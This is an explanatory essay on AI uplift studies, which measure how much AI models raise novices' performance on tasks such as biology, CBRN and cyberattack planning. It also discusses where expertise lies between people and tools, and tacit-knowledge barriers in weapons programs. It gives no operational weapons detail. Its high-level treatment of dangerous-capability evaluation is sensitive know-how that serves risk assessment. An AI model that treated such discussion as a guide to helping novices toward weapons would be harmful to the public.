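# Where expertise lies when people work with AI, and how to measure what AI adds for less experienced users

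## What uplift is and why it is measured

In AI research, uplift is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance, compared with how they or similar people perform without it. Researchers usually measure it with an experiment in which everyone attempts the same task but only some participants have the model. Most of the interest is in people with little training who attempt tasks that used to require an expert. Much of the published work concerns biology and computer security, because governments worry about misuse there, but researchers have also applied the method to programming, legal services and customer service.

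The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave a clear example in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions and put them to specialists with PhDs or comparable professional experience. The specialists scored 38%, and the best models of 2025 beat that score by around 60%. UK AISI also asked people with no scientific background to write a plan for a piece of virology laboratory work, a task that takes an expert several hours. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for participants with a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

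Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so an odds ratio can differ from a risk ratio, which is one success rate divided by the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise those odds to about 1.18, so about 54 in 100 would succeed. The risk ratio would be only 2.7.

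When a novice with a model writes a plan they probably could not have written alone, the model may have supplied all the expertise, with the novice merely passing the plan along. Or the novice may have supplied some of the judgment by asking sensible follow-up questions and rejecting a bad answer. Measuring uplift is not enough to distinguish these cases, because a participant who copies the model's answer can show the same gain as one who learns from it. But uplift has to be measured first, because if the control group does just as well, there is no gain to credit to the model.

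The 4.7 figure also covers only writing a plan. Testing whether people can carry out such a plan at the bench takes a separate trial. The UK government nevertheless spoke of systems helping non-experts "succeed at lab work" in its press release on these findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and carries out instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An agent is a model that takes actions itself, such as searching a database or running software, instead of only advising. This matters for uplift because an agent leaves less of the task to the user.

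A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score a model, usually without a human user. UK AISI's biology questions are an example.

"Novice" has no agreed definition, so a result for novices means little unless one knows whom the study recruited. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recruited ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science for its written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some knowledge of Python for its coding tasks. It counted all of them as biology novices based on self-reports. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sought people who knew a little about the subject.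 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Its biology participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology, but could not have finished a major or minor in the life sciences. A philosophy graduate who had never taken such a course could therefore be a novice in the first study and ineligible for the second.

The control group works without the model but normally keeps ordinary internet access, since people already have it. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign people to the groups by chance. If participants chose for themselves, the keener or more technical ones might pick the model, and nobody could tell whether their success came from the model or from their own keenness or skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran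 an RCT in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with cells, chemicals and other materials. They randomly chose which novices could consult LLMs and which had only the internet.

Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio:

U = HAI / H

U is the ratio of HAI, how well people perform with the model, to H, how well they perform without it. A U of 1 means that the model added nothing. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can compare a result in accuracy with a result in speed. But the ratio can mislead when few people succeed without the model. A rise from 1% to 5% success gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives a U of only 2, although it adds ten times as many successes. If nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat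 that as a warning that people can now do something they could not do at all before, though zero successes in a small control group may be due to chance.

### One word, several uses

In *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI), RAND, a nonprofit research organization, uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from access to AI. UK AISI initially used the term more narrowly. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its earlier name, described uplift evaluations as a way to assess how "bad actors" might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise ties uplift studies to potentially harmful tasks.

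The broad sense has since become more common. By the end of 2025, UK AISI was describing uplift studies simply as measuring what AI systems add for their users. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, defines them relative to a "status quo" such as the internet and does not include harm in the definition.

OpenAI (2024) has also used "uplift" to mean one model's improvement over another, with no people involved in the comparison. In the safety document for its o1 model, the company reported that o1 scored 59% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, "a meaningful uplift of 18%" over the older GPT-4o. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI asked whether its models gave "meaningful uplift beyond existing resources", meaning a gain for the people using them. A reader could easily confuse the two meanings.

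Some researchers would rather drop the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, catalogs the conflicting definitions and recommends "treatment effect" instead, because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer for much the same reason, but keep it because the field has largely settled on it. The complaint is fair, since UK AISI noted that the models of 2023 were frequently wrong and might even leave a novice worse off. The simplest remedy is to keep the word and allow uplift to be zero or negative.

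The broad sense also seems better, since uplift is calculated the same way whether the task is beneficial or harmful. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) would probably find this reasoning too hasty. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they argue that uplift "is not well defined" on its own, and that it becomes clear only once someone has described the actor, the actor's motives and the available resources. Their point matters most when choosing the task and outcome, because although uplift can be defined without describing an attacker, it is hard to know which uplift is worth measuring without doing so.

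### Why a benchmark score does not measure uplift

In a benchmark, an expert writes a clear question that includes the relevant details, a script sends it to the model, and a grader marks the reply, all without a user taking part. A novice has to notice that there is a problem, describe it, judge whether the answer is any good, and act on it. The novice can fail at any of these steps even when the model is able to produce the right answer.

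A benchmark also doesn't compare people working with the model to people working without it, as measuring uplift requires. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and a patient person with a search engine would also have found 90% of the answers, the model has added only speed. UK AISI's early work lacked this comparison too. In 2023 the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into tasks and compared LLMs with experts on each. They concluded that LLMs might help novices with a limited number of the tasks. But as the institute acknowledged, they had no group of people working without an LLM, so the conclusion was an informed guess.

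Including people in a test does not fix this if they have the wrong role. Vaccaro and colleagues point to a Google test in which specialists served as graders, judging a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions. The researchers make a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Red-teaming usually ends when the output appears, and nobody checks what a user could have done with it or found elsewhere.

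OpenAI's o1 tests show how wide the gap can be. Specialists who compared o1's answers with those of human experts judged o1's more accurate 75% of the time. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. That conclusion may well have been right for the models of 2024, but it was about novices, and the six people who spent a week working with o1 for these tests were biology experts.

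Benchmarks might still predict uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that would estimate U for a new model from its benchmark scores, so that researchers could use human trials only for spot checks. This is attractive because developers release models faster than anyone can run trials. But fitting the regression requires uplift measurements from many earlier models, and few such measurements exist.

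### A short history

The field is young. In 2023 Soice and colleagues held a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about hazardous biology. The exercise had no control group, as Gupta and colleagues note. Small planning studies followed in 2024. Researchers at RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, randomly assigning each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. OpenAI ran its own comparison with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. During 2025 developers ran more trials before releasing models, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was among the most active. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize the developers' studies as a group for faults including inadequate samples and missing control conditions. At the end of 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues reported a small trial in a working laboratory.

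The large trials came out in 2026. In February, Zhang and colleagues published a trial on computer-based biology tasks, and Hong and colleagues published one on laboratory work with 153 participants. In May, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) published *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND trial with 157 participants that UK AISI commissioned. In July, Gupta and colleagues published a study of written plans in all four CBRN domains. The public record is incomplete, though. In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for security or commercial reasons. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Publication also lags. Aguirre and colleagues began their trial in September 2025 with models such as OpenAI's GPT-5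 and published it eight months later.

### Why developers and governments want the number

Many of AI companies' own safety rules depend on whether a model gives people with little training real help. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. Anthropic has made a similar pledge about models that "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person could have got without the model, and estimating it requires a control group or something very like one.

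Helping novices is a concern mostly because they outnumber experts. An expert who can already do something dangerous gains less from a model, and there are few such experts. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to o1. It judged that the model could help experts with planning, but called the risk limited because those experts already had the knowledge. A model that enabled untrained people to do the same task would increase the number of people who could attempt it.

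Regulation is another reason to measure uplift. The EU AI Act sets evaluation requirements for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and RAND wrote its suggestions partly for those providers. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to go further and require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, also gives a practical reason. Many benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that the best models score near the top and the results no longer tell them apart. Trials with people can set harder tasks that are closer to the risk itself.

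Uplift studies often don't measure quite what decision-makers need to know. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate two questions: how well users can perform a task with AI today, and how well they would perform it after a model had been on the market for a few years and they had become much better at using it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how users will perform in those later years, but a trial that lasts a few weeks can measure only how participants perform now.

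## Deciding whether expertise belongs to the person, the tool or both

Measuring uplift does not show whose expertise produced the gain. Philosophers and sociologists debated similar questions long before chatbots existed, mostly about notebooks, instruments and ships' charts.

Suppose a shopkeeper who has never programmed uses a script to add up her daily sales, and the totals come out too high. She pastes the script into a chatbot, describes the problem, and gets back a corrected version with an explanation that the original counted some card payments twice. When she runs the new script, every day's total matches her till receipts except Tuesday's, and she remembers that a customer returned a coat that day. She tells the chatbot, which rewrites the script to subtract refunds, and then all the totals match. Did she debug the program, did the chatbot, or did they do it together?

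### Expertise in people and their communities

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason for placing expertise in people: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) uses the example of a face, which people can pick out from a million others without being able to say how. This kind of know-how, called tacit knowledge, is common in laboratory work.

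Polanyi argues in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that people rely on many clues they are barely aware of while they attend to what the clues add up to. A programmer may sense that a loop runs once too often before being able to say what gave it away. If he is right, a manual or a model's written explanation always leaves something out. A machine could still acquire the skill, since neural networks learned to recognize faces from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

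The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus described how a person acquires such knowledge in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report for the US Air Force that used pilots as one of its examples. A novice pilot reads the instruments and applies rules. A competent pilot recognizes patterns, such as an aircraft close to stalling. A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in light of a goal and, when landing, ignores the terrain beyond the far end of the runway. An expert responds without consulting any rule, and a master is at times completely absorbed in the task. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, by Rousse and Dreyfus, sets out a later version of the model that adds an "advanced beginner" stage after the novice.

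The evidence for the stages consists mostly of performers' own descriptions, because the brothers distrusted laboratory experiments. They did cite one in which 24 people had to work out which items to turn over to check whether a rule held. When the rule concerned sealed envelopes and stamps, 22 got it right, but only seven did when it concerned arbitrary symbols. The result supports the importance of concrete experience but is little evidence for the stages. The psychologist Fernand Gobet has objected that the model underrates analysis and search in expert thinking, and that experts depend on stored patterns that guide their search. The dispute matters less here because, on either view, a person builds up expertise through long practice.

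By that standard the shopkeeper is still a novice, because she has a programmer's result without having passed through any of a programmer's stages. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) compares generative AI to an elevator that takes people straight to a higher floor, where they may not know what to do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave a related warning in 1980, when they cautioned designers of training courses against sophisticated aids that might improve performance at one level but "would impede advancement to a higher stage".

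The sociologist Harry Collins places expertise in groups more than in individuals. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and he offered himself as a test case. According to *faking versus making*, an essay on the blog Back of Mind, physicists emailed the same half-dozen questions to Collins and to a physicist, who both had to answer without looking anything up. Most of the other physicists who then compared the answers could not tell which were Collins's.

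This distinction helps in interpreting uplift studies. A novice who copies a model's answers into a written test may appear to have interactional expertise without being able to do the work. The distinction matters less for the shopkeeper because a program is itself text, so a model that can write well about code can usually write the code too.

Collins does not credit language models with interactional expertise, although he holds that "language contains practice" and that enough immersion in a group's talk can stand in for doing its work. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) compares a person to a thermometer dipped in a liquid, because what people know depends on the groups in which they have been immersed. A model that learns from the internet has not grown up in any group, and Collins thinks this is why it produces fabrications as fluently as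 facts. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One apparently did not exist, and two were other authors' books with altered titles. He could spot the errors because he knew what he had written, but a stranger might well have believed the list.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that new scientific knowledge starts in conversation within small, closed groups, and that models have access only to the part that someone later writes down. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor and asked whether they would follow it up. They agreed that it was competently written but ignored it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was subtly wrong, and it read like one more attack on relativity. An outsider would have struggled to see any of this. Collins and Thorne grant that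 models are becoming better than people at "librarianship", but they conclude that "the intelligence is in the humans".

Collins and Thorne tested this with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining box. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch. All 20 answers were yes. They also asked people, and the ten whose answers they kept all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

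The contrast is striking, but it probably isn't enough to support the conclusion. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, two of them for giving no reasons. The models' advice is also correct for a contestant who still wants the car. The test still suggests that models in April 2025 followed a familiar pattern too readily. A more serious problem is that Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the question within a year or two, because people will have written about it by then. It is hard to see what result would count against the theory if failure is taken to show that models lack understanding and success is put down to somebody having written the answer down.

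Collins and Thorne also claim that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions. This claim looks too strong now that AI systems have proved theorems no human had proved. However, they allow that machines may contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the rules and progress consists of solving set puzzles, and they could argue that much of mathematics qualifies.

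Still, their account of the shopkeeper's success is partly right. Many programmers had run into bugs like hers and written about them, and the model learned from what they wrote. On this view, the expertise belonged to those programmers and the model delivered it to her.

### Expertise in the tool

A simpler description is that the knowledge needed to fix the script was in the model, and the shopkeeper, who lacked it, supplied only a goal. Where that knowledge originally came from seems irrelevant, since human experts also learn most of what they know from other people.

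One objection is that an encyclopedia also holds knowledge, and nobody calls it an expert. But an expert also finds the relevant knowledge, understands it and works out how it applies to the problem. If the shopkeeper had owned a programming manual containing every fact she needed, she would still have been stuck, because she would have had to find the right page, understand it and work out what it meant for her script.

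The chatbot Digital Andy shows how much of this work a tool can take over. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe in *ChatGPT, extended* how they built it to answer questions about co-author Andy Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, into 7,931 paragraphs. Software converted each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the 20 paragraphs whose numbers are closest. It sends these and the question to a language model, which writes an answer.

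Smart and colleagues also tried cutting the same publications into longer sections instead of paragraphs. Asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the version with paragraphs answered correctly, while the version with sections failed to recognize that Clark had a cat. Both versions had the same books and articles to draw on, but only the first found the right passage, which readers of an encyclopedia have to do for themselves.

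The shopkeeper's chatbot adapted general knowledge about double counting to her script. An agent could also have run the new version and checked it for errors. An encyclopedia's owner has to do these steps themselves, so the objection weakens as the tool takes over more of them. Collins and Thorne's word "librarianship" also starts to seem too modest, because adapting knowledge to someone's problem, rather than just finding it, is a consultant's job.

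The remaining objection is that someone has to recognize a wrong answer. A good consultant knows when a question is beyond them. Collins and Thorne say that people assess their own expertise before they make a claim and that language models don't. A paper in the same line of research, *more problems of large language models in comparison with human* (2026), lists such "failures of reflexivity" among 13 ways models go wrong. But the difference may be one of degree. Smart and colleagues describe systems that use the probabilities of the words in a draft answer to estimate whether it is good, and look for more information if it probably isn't.

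The model also had no information about the coat. A tool can have all the programming expertise a task requires and still fail because it lacks a fact about one shop. People who favor this account can reply that clients routinely give facts to human experts without becoming experts themselves, as when a patient tells a doctor about a fever.

Rousse and Scapini defend the user's contribution even when the tools did nearly everything. One of them has an eight-year-old daughter who made a song in an afternoon, using ChatGPT for the lyrics and a program called Suno for the music. A friend asked whether she had learned anything. Rousse and Scapini answer that she learned to guide the tools and to tell when the lyrics expressed what she wanted. That seems fair for a song, where her own taste is the standard, but it is less reassuring for a computer program, which can have errors even when its user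 is happy with it.

### Expertise in the pair

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard a US Navy helicopter carrier, makes the best-known case for treating people and tools as one system. Near land, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings. A third wrote the numbers in a log, and a fourth drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. None of these sailors found the position alone, and the chart let them draw lines instead of doing trigonometry. Hutchins concluded that the team and its instruments did the computing together.

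In 1998 the philosophers Clark and Chalmers made a bolder claim about individuals in *The Extended Mind*. According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, Hutchins's approach studies how work spreads across people, objects and practices, while the extended mind concerns whether an outside resource has become part of one person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

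Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

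They did not think that every handy source of information qualifies. Otto's notebook has four relevant features:

- He rarely acts without it when it would be useful.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary. A book that Otto consulted only once would be much less likely to count. They expected the internet to fail on several points for most people.

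Could a chatbot pass if its user cannot check its answers? Suppose the shopkeeper starts using hers every day. It is on her phone and she can ask it something in seconds, so it meets the requirements of constant availability and easy access except during an outage. An article in New Scientist reports Clark's own concern that people who extend their thinking into generative AI become vulnerable if the service fails.

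Automatic trust is one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting information as a person's belief, but it would be an absurd test of expertise. Otto has some reason to trust his notebook, since he wrote it. The shopkeeper cannot read code, yet she would meet the condition if she accepted every answer, but not if she compared the totals with her receipts. The beliefs that meet the condition can also be false, as with the twin of Otto whom Clark and Chalmers imagine writing down 51st Street by mistake. The notebook still contains the twin's belief about where the museum is, and he walks to the wrong street. Similarly, a chatbot that met every condition might only give its user false beliefs that she held with confidence.

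A chatbot also fits the prior acceptance criterion poorly, because it writes new sentences that the user has never seen, while Otto's notebook returns what he put into it. Some philosophers think this difference calls for a new concept. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes one for people who write or draw with generative AI, and discusses risks such as creative atrophy. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, worry that such systems are likely to replace students' own thinking. If they do, they are hard to describe as extensions of that thinking.

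The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa rejected the extended mind. They argued that Clark and Chalmers had confused being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, but the pencil does not think. Adams and Aizawa also held that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas ink marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Defenders of the extended mind answer that what matters is the role information plays in guiding action, wherever it is.

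It is unclear which side of that line a language model falls on. It does far more than a notebook, but its words come from human writing. Smart and colleagues avoid the question by suggesting that readers who are uncomfortable with the term "extended thinking" use "extended computing" instead. Researchers who measure uplift can also avoid it, because they can score what the shopkeeper achieves without deciding where her mind ends. Adams and Aizawa's warning still applies in practice, because being connected to an expert, such as an electrician on the phone, does not make someone an expert.

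Smart and colleagues also ask who is in charge. Otto decides when to open his notebook. In Digital Andy, a separate app receives the question, finds the passages, calls the language model and displays the answer, and the model runs only when the app calls it. They conclude that the model is probably not the center of an extended system, though they note in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that the three don't all agree on how much the problem matters. The same question applies to human users. The shopkeeper noticed that Tuesday was wrong and went back to the model, much as Otto goes to his notebook. Someone who hands a goal to an agent and accepts whatever comes back has a weaker claim that the agent extends their abilities.

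Rousse and Scapini describe a real case that resembles the shopkeeper's. An accountant they call Maya had 15 years of experience in restaurant accounting when her employer gave her three months to build a revenue system in Power BI, a data visualization program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT that didn't work. She did better once she asked ChatGPT to explain the steps and compared the results with her own Excel reports and the company's accounts. For instance, she noticed when the model returned figures for the whole fiscal year although she had asked for specific days. She now produces complex code, though she doesn't understand its syntax as a trained programmer would.

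Maya's story is a single anonymized case with no comparison group, from a consulting job led by one of the people who reported it, so it cannot show how often this works. It does show how someone can check a result they could not have produced. It also suggests that a person and a tool may be too small a unit. When Maya could not work out how to structure her data, a financial controller in Mexico City, whom she had met through a WhatsApp group, walked her through it. Hutchins's picture of a team fits this better than the example of Otto and his notebook.

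### What changes when one part is removed or replaced

These accounts predict different results when someone changes one part of the arrangement and leaves the rest alone. The predictions below are for performance on the same kind of task. The pair account has two sets of predictions, because Hutchins's sailors and Otto's notebook suggest different results.

| Where the expertise lies | Remove the tool | Replace the user | Replace the model |
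|---|---|---|---|
| In the person | Little change, though work may be slower | Worse if the new user is less skilled | Little change |
| In the tool | Falls to what the user can do with other resources | Little change if the new user has the same goal | Rises or falls with the new model's quality |
| In a division of labor | Falls until something else does the missing work | Little change if the new user can do the same part | Little change if the new model can do the same part |
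| In a close coupling | Falls sharply | Worse even if the new user is equally skilled | Worse even if the new model is equally good |

A navy expects its sailors to come and go, and the crew can still navigate the ship if each newcomer knows the job. But if Otto swapped notebooks with an equally careful stranger, neither would have the information they rely on.

Removing the tool is the simplest test but often the least decisive. If the shopkeeper can no longer fix her scripts, the expertise was not hers alone, but it might have been the model's or the pair's. If nothing changes, the result is also hard to interpret. Smart and colleagues imagine that Inga uses a notebook although she could remember the address. Losing the notebook would do her little harm, yet it may have played the same part as Otto's notebook whenever she used it. The result can also depend on when the test is done. On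 one voyage Hutchins's crew lost their gyrocompass, which gave them true bearings, and had to calculate corrections by hand. They struggled at first and then settled into a new division of labor that nobody had planned, so a test in the first few minutes would have underestimated them.

Replacing the user better separates what the tool can do from what the pair can do, if researchers choose the replacement well. Swapping in another shopkeeper with the same records would reveal little. A better replacement would have the script and the same goal but no receipts and no memory of the coat. If that person also gets correct totals, the result did not depend on the shopkeeper's knowledge. If Tuesday's total stays wrong, she was contributing something, even though she knew no programming. Researchers could then test an experienced programmer without the receipts to learn whether coding skill makes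 up for not knowing the shop.

Replacing the model can also help show where the expertise lies. If results depend mostly on the model's quality and hardly at all on who is using it, most of the expertise is in the tool. If skilled users get good results even from a poor model because they catch its mistakes, more of it is in the people. If Collins is right, switching to another model trained on the same writing should not help with matters that practitioners discuss but never write down. The apocalypse puzzle was a rough test of this. All 20 models gave the same advice, but they may simply have treated it as the standard puzzle.

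The best evidence for a close coupling would come from replacing users and models in the same study. Researchers could divide each score into parts:

score = overall average + user effect + model effect + pairing effect

The user effect is how far a person's average score across all the models lies above or below the overall average, and the model effect is how far a model's average across all the users does. The pairing effect is the part of a score that remains after accounting for the overall average and these two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each spend a month working with a different model and score 80. They then swap models and each scores 60. Both people and both models average 70, so the user and model effects are zero. The pairing effect adds 10 points when people have the model they know and subtracts 10 when they don't.

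That result may just mean that people need time to get used to a different model. Researchers could check by giving both people another month with the new one. If their scores return to 80, the drop came from losing practice with a particular tool, which they were able to build up again.

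## Breaking a task into the kinds of knowledge it needs

The expertise behind a result can come from different places at different steps. The shopkeeper's model knew how to rewrite a script, while she knew about the returned coat. To find such divisions before running an experiment, researchers can list the steps of a task and ask four questions about each:

- Has anyone written down the knowledge it needs, somewhere the person could find it?
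- If not, could someone who has the knowledge put it into words?
- Does the step need practiced hands, or a practiced eye or nose?
- Does it need several people who know how to work together?

Baking bread takes several kinds of knowledge. A recipe gives the weight of the flour. It may not explain what to do when the dough is too wet, but an experienced baker could tell a beginner in a sentence. Kneading takes practice, even for a beginner who has read a perfect description of it. If a bakery has to deliver 60 loaves by seven every morning, its bakers also need to know what their colleagues are about to do.

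### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Researchers who study weapons programs sort tacit knowledge into three types, using a classification that Revill and Jefferson adapted from Collins. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) define the three types in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*.

Weak tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, because the people who have it are unable or unwilling to explain it, or because explaining it isn't practical. The baker's advice about wet dough is an example. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives another from the laboratory, where experienced workers recognize when a bubble in a sample container is distorting a measurement. A beginner may only need to ask the right person to learn this kind of knowledge.

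Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people can learn only by doing. Olvera's example is the instruction to "pipette gently". A pipette moves small, measured amounts of liquid, and how gently to use it depends on the material, the volume and the pipette. Experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure by feel.

Communal tacit knowledge develops when people with different expertise work together, and no single member of the group has all of it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programs, argues that this knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she adds that an organization's habits and the way it divides work also affect whether people can learn from one another.

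These types can overlap, since a bakery crew could write its routine on the wall. The types a task needs also depend on the available equipment. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes how a standard method of copying DNA once worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it and train people to use it. An analysis of a task therefore has to specify the equipment, though better equipment rarely removes the need for skill. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) reports Collins's argument that even a bread machine with an instruction manual requires some tacit knowledge.

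### How long the skills take to learn

You can't tell how hard knowledge is to learn from its type. Riding a bicycle, Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge, may take a child only an afternoon to learn. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar faults can take years, even if each diagnosis can be stated in one sentence.

In October 2026 scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio published a scale of laboratory skills based on how hard they are to acquire. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and their co-authors give these estimates:

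| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual technique | Pipetting, keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure | Doing the steps in order and on time, without missing any | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting it to different equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years |
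| Troubleshooting new failures | Diagnosing problems that the documentation doesn't cover | Years |

The scientists based these estimates on their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they don't report timing any learners. The ordering is plausible, but the durations are rough. "Weeks" could mean a few evenings or several hundred hours.

Only the entry for manual technique gives separate learning times with and without supervision. The difference suggests that a good supervisor saves a beginner a few weeks. A model that did part of the supervisor's job could save some of that time, but is unlikely to save more. It could save much more time on troubleshooting, because a user might get a diagnosis from the model without spending years learning to make one.

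Jia and colleagues cite the number of people who have basic skills as evidence that those skills are easy to acquire. US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer new biological systems. The degree figure shows that the skills are common, but not that a person working alone would learn them quickly, because students usually spend years on a degree and have teachers.

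Jefferson and colleagues use iGEM to support the opposite conclusion. Teams typically got a lot of guidance from senior faculty, and the students with biology training did most of the daily laboratory work. One student who wanted laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics and apply them. But iGEM teams try to build things that nobody has built before, which takes skills at the hard end of SecureBio's scale. Their difficulties are therefore weaker evidence of whether a novice could follow an established procedure.

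People disagree even about how hard pipetting is. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A reader who has handled DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and familiarity with a pipette are enough for the vast majority of solutions. Neither offers data, but timing a group of beginners would be a fairly easy way to settle the question.

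### The evidence from weapons programs

Governments with money and trained scientists have struggled to build weapons from other people's instructions. In 1995 Mackenzie and Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, used this history to argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. They point out that in 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support to copy it, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original.

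MacKenzie and Spinardi's longer account, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, also draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of US weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found he couldn't. Others said a new designer with a background in relevant physics took five years to become useful.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The Soviet and British programs also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Some of the designers' statements came from a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which gave them a reason to stress that experience was irreplaceable. The foreign programs all seem to have succeeded in their first tests, usually without much personal contact with an earlier program. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that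 somebody might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

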